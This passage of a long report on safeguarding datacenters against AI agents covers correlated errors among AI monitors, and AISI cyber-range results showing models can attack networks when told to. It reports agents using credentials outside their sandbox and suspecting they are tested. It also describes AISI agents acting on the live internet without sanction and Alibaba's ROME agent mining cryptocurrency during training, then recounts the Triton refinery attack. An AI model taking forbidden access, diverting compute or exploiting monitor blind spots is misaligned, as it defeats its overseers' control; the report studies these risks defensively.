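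The versions again did not fail independently, though the departure from independence was smaller. Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three versions vote, 17,296 groups in all. Average failures dropped from 387 to 131, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages overstate how much voting helped. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Voting easily corrects for one bad program, but it did almost nothing about the fault that many programs shared. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, while the 20 other faulty programs averaged about 406 on their own. So a group of three usually either had no failures or failed about as often as one faulty program.

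Changing the coding product or the language helped only a little. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs from the same product and 55% of pairs from different products. It was true of 63% of pairs in the same language and 55% of pairs in different languages. The study doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the product around it.

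The choice of product made a clearer difference to how often programs failed. None of the eleven Codex programs that passed the screen ever failed, while every other product had at least one faulty program. Someone who knew this beforehand would have done better to use one Codex program than to hold a vote.

### Hard specifications and ambiguous ones

Most of the agents' failures came from two of the 15 conditions. Both require finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, the smallest circle's diameter is about the distance between the two outer points, while the circle through all three can be far larger.

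Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their own breakdown suggests difficulty more than ambiguity, because the circle mistake is a geometry error. They did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, where the specification doesn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the choice changes the answer after rounding. A "failure" there may only mean that a program and the reference program are based on different readings of the specification. Knight and Leveson had considered the same explanation in 1986 and rejected it because an earlier experiment had exposed the specification's unclear passages.

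Ambiguous specifications are still a problem when one agent checks another. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent misreads a specification and writes its own tests, the tests will confirm the misreading. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same misreading from the first agent's code or notes.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 faulty engineering simulations that AI agents had written and checked themselves. In 71 (28.5%), the program and the agent's own check shared an error or an untested assumption. In one case, the model Kimi K3 misunderstood a material property and used the same misunderstanding to work out the expected test results.

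### A wider test with 224 problems

Both missile experiments used a single problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) studied the same question in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then measured the benefit of a majority vote as a share of what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

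With three programs it delivered 43% of the benefit, and with five programs 44%. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. The source of the programs made the biggest difference:

| Groups of three | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore helps more than rewording the request, and a well-chosen pair of models did even better, at 59%. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS, one of the models in that pair, scored 0.98 on its own.

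Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. There were about twice as many edge-case tests, which makes an overlap easier to detect and may explain part of the increase. The greater overlap is still a reason for caution about safeguards, which tend to matter most in unusual conditions.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same mistake. Programs that look diverse in testing may therefore fail together on an untested input.

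### Shared errors among language models

A model that monitors an agent will probably answer questions about the agent's actions rather than write programs, so measurements of models' answers are more relevant to monitoring.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, which mostly used questions with ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models that shared a developer or a basic architecture agreed a few percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

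A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Using both would have given a buyer almost no diversity.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree most of the time anyway:

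CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

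Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but the effect remained after correcting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was better. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes.

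Newer models seem to continue the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

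n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Gemini models shared with one another. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would probably raise many false alarms as monitors.

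The results for code don't fit this pattern neatly. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways because they avoided the simple mistakes that weaker models shared. Their study left out the largest models and measured something different, so both findings may be right. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that better models will be more independent monitors.

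### How much a second model adds

Several of these studies test whether diversity helps by taking a majority vote among models, and the results are poor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) chose groups of models for their diversity, which reduced wrong majority answers only from 15.4 to 14.4 per 100 questions.

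However, a system with two monitors can block a command when either one flags it, rather than relying on a vote. In this one-out-of-two arrangement, a harmful command gets through only if both monitors miss it, though false alarms increase. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for this case. If two checkers miss a fraction p₁ and p₂ of problems, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

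P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two monitors each miss 8% of harmful commands, and their errors are as correlated as those of the three leading judges (0.56). Both would then miss 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.0736, or about 4.8%, of harmful commands. The second monitor would catch about 40% of what the first one misses, whereas an independent monitor would catch 92%. The correlation comes from judging chatbot responses, so this example only illustrates what "partly independent" could mean.

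The formula also shows why choosing a different model family may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge the same factual claims. By one method, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. A checker whose errors are less correlated with the first checker's may also make more of them. For example, if two checkers each accept 20% of false claims with a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Replacing one with a checker that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but if the new checker accepts 25% of false claims, the overlap is 9.5%. An operator choosing a second monitor should therefore consider its error rate as well as its family.

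Using the same model twice is probably the worst choice. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which one instance of a model handed work to another. In 90% of the cases where at least one instance failed, both did. Changing the model made shared failures less common, but changing only the vendor did not.

All of this evidence comes from writing code, answering questions and rating text. The models weren't monitoring commands to pumps or servers, and no program was trying to make another one fail. The 4.8% figure would be too optimistic against an agent searching for its monitors' blind spots, but these experiments don't show by how much.

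### Checks of another kind

A check can look very different from a language model and still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two models that choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Ordinary language models repeated 96% of the errors that one of the two, Jev, was most confident about, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tried classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. The classifiers were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

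Fixed rules, mathematical proofs and physical limits work differently from AI monitors. For example, a rule that rejects any coolant setpoint above 45 degrees doesn't have to interpret the agent's reasons for wanting 50. Ghanem's argument for fixed rules and proofs is persuasive, but none of these experiments measured how often such checks and AI monitors fail on the same cases.

*Bounded Loops* notes that AI models increasingly write the code for fixed checks, and that these models may come from the same family as the model being checked. A model that overlooks a case when it writes a program may overlook it again when it writes the check. The check will then behave predictably but miss that case every time. *Bounded Loops* proposes an experiment to measure this, in which one model plants faults and either the same model or a different one writes the checks.

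Testing can expose a shared fault but cannot establish extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. US aviation practice, for example, allows critical aircraft systems about one failure in a billion hours. A million trials in which two monitors never failed together would be little evidence that they meet a target a thousand times stricter. A simple physical limit is easier to trust at that level because engineers can calculate how it will behave if it is correctly sized and maintained.

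## Tests of whether AI agents could or would reach their own infrastructure

An AI agent could take control of its own infrastructure only if it was able to reach the controls and tried to. Researchers test ability and inclination separately. To measure ability, they tell an agent to break into a simulated network and see how far it gets. To measure inclination, they give it ordinary work in a setting where it could also gain unauthorized access, and count how often it does. Success on the first kind of test shows that an agent can attack when told to, but it is no evidence that the agent would do so unasked.

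The most detailed public tests of ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that an agent must work through without human help.

### From a weakly defended company to a hardened one

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company with weak defenses. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker must steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

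"Cooling Tower" is the AISI range that most resembles a datacenter's power and cooling equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed this range in April, but AISI cautioned that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

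Three in ten may sound low, but an agent can often try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts and responds. That was true on these two ranges, where there were no active defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the models.

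AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), AISI wanted to find out whether a model could find a way through a network whose design had passed a security review and which had no planted weaknesses. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the setup. The office, management and research systems each had a separate directory of accounts and permissions. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and automated security software ran on the machines. The agents were given only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers on the research side.

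AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

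| Range | What it simulates | First reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system and the IT around it | May 2026: a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted weakness | December 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12, and GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs |

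Zero Energy is relevant to datacenters because software enforced the separation between its parts, as it does in the NVIDIA designs where an out-of-band network shares switches with other traffic. The result suggests that software-enforced separation is a poor choice for the only barrier. It doesn't show that the models could cross into management controllers or building equipment, because their targets were Windows computers.

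### What made Zero Energy easier

AISI switched off the safeguards that are normally meant to make OpenAI's models refuse this kind of work. Security software ran automatically on the network, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

A mistake in the setup of the range's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This weakens the result as a test of an outside attacker, but the mistake is realistic. It remained even though AISI built the range with a specialist security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture.

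Other differences from a real network are harder to interpret. Zorz notes that the range was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in most organizations. Old equipment usually helps an attacker, so leaving it out may have made the test harder. AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the results led the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organizations to reassess their resilience now.

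Irregular, an outside evaluator, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the two models. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's findings, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had the gaps just described. The model scored 52% on evasion, close to its predecessor's 51%. If that category reflects how well a model avoids detection, a network with people watching it may resist attacks better than AISI's did.

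Under its safety rules, OpenAI places a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

### Closer to pumps and breakers

Three other projects in 2026 tested models on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covers a study by the security company Frenos, which asked ten models to plan attacks on systems such as water treatment controls. In 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. Frenos gave the models information about their targets and did not disclose which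 models it had tested. Producing a plan is also far short of carrying out an attack, because equipment may not behave as planned.

The consulting firm Booz Allen went further by testing agents on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and found other approaches when something blocked them. In one case, an agent started from a compromised machine at the network's edge and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This is probably the most worrying of the ability tests for a datacenter, because the agents moved real equipment. However, Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services and have a commercial interest in alarming results.

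Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a third project, in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The aim was to find weaknesses before an attacker did. Researchers could test a simulated datacenter cooling system the same way.

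No public test appears to have given an agent a realistic copy of its own datacenter's facility controls. The AISI ranges and the water plants represent other parts of the economy, so an agent that broke into one gained no control over the electricity, cooling or off switch of the machines it was running on. The tests therefore can't show whether existing datacenter safeguards would stop a capable agent, or whether an agent would treat its own off switch differently from any other target.

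All these tests were staged. People told the agents to attack and often gave them a foothold or a description of the target, and in AISI's case they also removed the agents' safeguards and the defenders. Real facilities also have staff who would notice a pump stopping. But an agent that works in a datacenter already has credentials, documentation and a legitimate reason to send traffic, so the extra starting access in these tests is close to what it would normally have. The tests seem to give stronger grounds for worrying that a capable agent could reach the equipment than that it could do so unnoticed, which most of them did not measure.

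### How often models use access nobody gave them

Developers test inclination with a sandbox, a restricted environment that is supposed to contain everything the agent may use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the sandbox is deliberately weak, so the agent can get at credentials or files outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used them:

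| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If the figures carry over to real work, the drop from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement. A rate of 3.1% would still mean about 31 uses of forbidden access for every thousand similar opportunities, and an agent that works around the clock may come across many. The drop also shows how much the rate can vary between models from one developer, so an operator who relied on an agent's good behavior as a safeguard would need to measure it again with every new version.

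The model may also have detected that it was being tested, which is a more serious problem. According to the same article, Mythos 5.2 raised this possibility more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

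Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, a the rate at which it uses forbidden access in those scenarios, and b the rate in the rest. The developer measures

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

but wants to know b, the rate when the model thinks the work is real. Suppose s is 96%, borrowing AISI's figure from its different test. If the model never misbehaved when suspicious, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean that b is 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. If it behaved the same either way, b would be 3.1%. The overall figure is compatible with both.

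The higher number is very unlikely to be right. A model can mention the possibility of a test without acting on it, and one that suspects tests everywhere may behave the same way in real work. Suspicion could also raise the measured rate if a model breaks rules because it thinks the situation is a game. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the test alone, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating what one will do in a datacenter. Comparisons are also unreliable when one model is more suspicious than another.

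Agents' behavior outside a sandbox is some evidence of whether they could or would reach their own infrastructure. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. The agents were allowed to use the internet, but not in this way. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Because the agents were working on a hacking task, the 8% rate is weak evidence of how agents with ordinary jobs would behave.

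### An agent in training that mined cryptocurrency

An incident at Alibaba was closer to a case of an agent misusing the infrastructure it ran on. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a model that writes software and carries out other long tasks. The developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. ROME could call tools and run code during this training.

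Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times and in several training runs.

The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with records from the training system. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the developers found in the model's logs that the agent had started those actions itself. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining. In the case the developers found most striking, it had also opened a remote-access connection from a cloud machine to an outside computer, which can get around controls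 on incoming traffic. The task prompts didn't ask for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

The alarm came from outside the training software. *Let It Flow* states that the first signal did not come from the training curves, the charts developers watch to see whether a model is improving. But the team needed the training system's own logs to connect the traffic to the agent. Editing those logs would not have let an agent stop the firewall from raising the alarm, but it might have left the team looking for an intruder.

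The developers call the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of training, meaning that it was a means to some other end. They have good evidence of what the agent did but weaker evidence of why. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't obviously help with a programming task, and the agent may have been reproducing patterns from code in its training data. The developers also don't report how many episodes were involved or how much computing time the agent used. For datacenter security, the agent's motive matters less than that it had tools and a sandbox that didn't fully contain it, and took GPUs for a purpose nobody had set. The developers responded by creating training examples in which an agent is tempted to violate security but acts safely.

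At both Alibaba and AISI, people discovered the agent's behavior because data crossed a network boundary that was monitored from outside the agent. That kind of monitoring would miss an agent that misused a permission it already had. For example, a firewall would treat a harmful coolant request sent over the approved channel as normal traffic.

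## The 2017 attack on a refinery's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers took over a workstation that could program the safety controllers at a Saudi refinery and used it to load malware onto the controllers. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes it as the first publicly known malware built to target a safety instrumented system (SIS). The controllers shut the refinery down twice that summer, but the attack caused no physical damage. Dragos called the malware Trisis, the security company FireEye called it Triton, and the US government called it HatMan.

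Much of the official account consists of allegations in a US indictment that prosecutors unsealed in March 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defense ministry research institute, of carrying out the attack with others. It doesn't name the refinery. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy, also names Petro Rabigh.

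### The plant and its controllers

Petro Rabigh is a 3,000-acre refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea, launched as a joint venture between Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. A 2019 E&E News investigation describes the worst case there as an explosion or a release of hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas.

The refinery used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Some protected the burners and the sulfur recovery units. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service.

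### Two shutdowns

The attackers were in the company's office network by May 2017. Idaho National Laboratory and E&E News both blame a poorly configured firewall, although the indictment doesn't explain how the attackers got in, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The attackers moved to a server that stored plant records, then used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation. It belonged to the ordinary control system but was also connected to the safety controllers.

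On June 2, the attackers installed an early version of the malware on one controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. This mistake gave the attackers two more months. It was understandable, because a controller that trips safely behaves much the same whether a part has worn out or someone has altered its program.

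The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on August 4. The attackers had installed a new version of the malware on one controller, and within hours it was on others too. Control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor.

Accounts differ on how much of the plant stopped. Idaho National Laboratory says six controllers started a shutdown that halted the whole facility for ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. E&E News says two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The revenue figure fits the second version better, because the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or roughly $25 million a day, which makes $938,000 less than an hour's sales. However, the figure may cover only part of the loss.

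This time the engineers looked beyond the controllers and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which are normally kept apart. Saudi Aramco sent a team, led by Julian Gutmanis according to E&E News's sources, that found Triton's files among a lot of other malware. CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers* reports that Schneider Electric's technicians at first mistook the code for ordinary plant software.

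The attackers deleted their tools from the workstations when they realized they had been discovered, but they didn't leave. When the company changed its passwords and added a second step to logins, the attackers found a way to capture the new login codes. Meanwhile, the refinery had restarted. Gutmanis later said that the responders "couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems", according to WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. FireEye and Dragos published their analyses in December, six months after the first shutdown.

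Idaho National Laboratory thinks the company could have recognized the attack much sooner. It counts 41 signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown, 14 of which staff had a good chance of noticing, and estimates that acting on them could have cut the time to recognize the attack to under ten days. The lab's analysts made this estimate in hindsight, knowing which signs mattered, while the refinery's staff would have had to pick them out from everything else happening on the network.

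### The networks

The safety controllers should have been unreachable from the office network. Idaho National Laboratory says the refinery's network was apparently designed properly, with a firewall and a buffer network between IT and operational technology (OT), but the buffer network was badly configured. Once the attackers reached the engineering workstation, no other network barrier separated them from the safety controllers.

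According to Dragos, plants make this connection because sharing a network saves money on wiring and support and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their ordinary screens. Some owners instead put the SIS behind a firewall that lets readings out and blocks commands, and keep the programming workstation behind it too. An engineer then has to walk to that workstation to change a safety program, but safety programs change much less often than the control system does.

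The connection also made two protection layers, the control system and the SIS, less independent of each other. An intruder who had reached both could create a dangerous condition and disable the safeguard against it. E&E News reports that investigators at Petro Rabigh took the attackers' access to the SIS as a sign that they had breached the control system too.

### The key switch

Each controller also had a physical key switch. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, explains that nobody can reprogram a controller whose key is set to "RUN" or "REMOTE" without first turning it to "PROGRAM". According to Dark Reading's account of the indictment, the attackers discovered that some controllers were already in PROGRAM, while others needed their keys turned. E&E News reports that they were able to overwrite only the ones left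 in PROGRAM.

The switch protected the controllers wherever staff had set it correctly, even though the attackers had already got past firewalls and passwords. It was probably the refinery's most successful preventive safeguard. The attack didn't test it very hard, though, because the attackers could work on unlocked controllers and had little reason to spend time on the locked ones.

ICS-CERT points out two limits of the key switch. First, a compromised controller would carry out the attackers' commands whatever the key's position, so turning the key back afterward would not remove the attackers. This suggests that the switch works by setting which changes the controller's software accepts. A boiler's relief valve, by contrast, has no software to corrupt. Second, the key must be in PROGRAM whenever the safety program is updated to match changes in the plant, and an attacker with months to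 spare can wait for such an update.

Idaho National Laboratory says operators at the refinery saw alarms from the safety controllers while the malware was being installed, and its list of warning signs includes alarms that controllers were in PROGRAM mode. The alarms could have exposed the problem, but the operators dismissed them because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. If a controller's key stays in PROGRAM for weeks, the PROGRAM alarm looks the same on the day of an attack as on any other day.

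### Three processors with one program

A validation check inside the controllers was the safeguard that finally worked. According to Idaho National Laboratory, responders found that the program code on the redundant processors had failed this check, so the controllers had shut the process down. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry, attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The two explanations are compatible, since a faulty change by the malware could leave the processors out of sync.

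This was a success for redundancy, but a limited one. The three processors are there to handle random faults, such as a memory error in one of them. If someone alters the program identically on all three, their outputs will match and the vote won't detect the change.

CISA's *HatMan* (2019) describes a later test of the malware with its known bugs fixed, which confirmed that an attacker could have run code of their choice on the controller. The triple redundancy at Petro Rabigh caught a flawed alteration but would probably have missed one without bugs.

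Having several controllers didn't help much either. According to the FBI, the malware was written for one controller model with a small range of firmware versions, and the refinery had at least six units it could infect. This was a common-cause failure, and using a different model in some positions would have forced the attackers to develop a second version of the malware. But Dragos doubts that the choice of brand protects anyone, arguing that the attackers picked the refinery first and then wrote malware for whatever safety system it had.

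### What the attackers wanted

The official accounts agree that the attackers reached the safety controllers and altered some of them, and that the refinery shut down safely. The attackers' goal is less certain.

The Department of Justice alleges that the attackers designed the malware to disable the safety systems while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. FireEye's Mandiant unit, which investigated the incident, had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with "moderate confidence", as quoted by Security Affairs. Mandiant also thought the shutdown was unintentional.

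Dragos was more cautious at the time. It didn't have the files containing the replacement safety program, so it couldn't tell what the altered controllers would have done. It thought this kind of attack was more likely aimed at a plant shutdown than at physical destruction, because a shutdown is much easier to achieve. That explanation is less convincing for Petro Rabigh, where the attackers had already caused a shutdown in June, yet stayed for two more months and came back with a better version of the malware. Sources told E&E News that the attackers had meant to keep their access and wait.

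Disabling a safety system doesn't cause an accident by itself. ICS-CERT noted in 2017 that a process working correctly will keep working without its safety system. To cause an explosion, the attackers would also have needed to disrupt the process. By 2019, CISA thought it very likely that someone had developed a tool for disrupting the process alongside Triton, but nobody had found one. The belief that the refinery narrowly escaped a disaster therefore depends on a second attack for which there is no direct evidence.

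Suspicion first fell on an Iranian group that had also probed the refinery's networks. In 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion to the Russian institute, partly through an internet address registered there, and E&E News reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020. The evidence about motive is weaker. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and some observers have suggested that the refinery was a convenient place to practice.

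### Luck or design

Luck and design both contributed to the shutdowns. Schneider Electric's engineers had built the controller to compare its processors and shut the plant down if they didn't match. They intended this check for random faults, but it also worked against the attackers, who luckily were clumsy. Design deserves somewhat more credit than it would after a single shutdown, because the controllers tripped again even though the attackers had two months after June to correct their mistakes.

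Two shutdowns are too few to estimate how reliable the check was, because a check that caught only half of such changes would catch two in a row a quarter of the time. Idaho National Laboratory also reports that the attackers tested their software several times between June and August, apparently without causing a shutdown. The public record doesn't show how many of those tests altered a controller.

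If the malware had worked properly and the attackers had then disrupted the process, the refinery would have depended on any remaining safeguards. CISA's warning about physical harm makes an exception for plants with additional safety mechanisms, and Dragos expected the usual layers of protection to limit the damage in most cases. CISA also said it could not assess the effect on any individual plant.

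### Recommendations and later activity

Most of the official advice is about keeping attackers away from the controllers. The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting their programming workstations to any other network. Where other systems need readings from the SIS, it recommends a unidirectional gateway, which lets data out but no commands in. Controllers should be in locked cabinets, with procedures for changing key positions and regular audits of the keys. Operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a key is in PROGRAM, though Petro Rabigh's experience suggests that the alarm does little unless someone has to find out why it is on. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), a joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and DOE, adds that plants should regularly test their manual controls so that critical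 functions can continue if the control networks have to go offline.

ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) lists two vulnerabilities that the government and Schneider Electric found during the investigation, although Dragos had initially reported that the malware didn't exploit any flaw in the product. The company released a corrected version in June 2018. In 2022, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

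CISA didn't think the controllers' built-in security features were an effective defense. Some controllers accepted programming only from approved addresses, and newer models required digital certificates. But an attacker who controls the programming workstation has the approved address and can use the certificates stored there. CISA preferred using several layers of defense to keep attackers from reaching the controllers.

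In the weeks after the August shutdown, the attackers got back into Petro Rabigh's network and broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded. According to the indictment, they then researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them between February and July 2018. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* covers an intrusion at a second facility, which FireEye disclosed in April 2019. SecurityWeek reports that the group also targeted sites elsewhere in the world that used other types of safety system.

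In March 2022, the FBI judged that the institute was still targeting the global energy sector and that someone could design a similar attack on other manufacturers' safety systems. In a joint advisory published the same day, the agencies said they had no information that these attackers had intentionally disrupted any US energy infrastructure.

### What carries over to a datacenter

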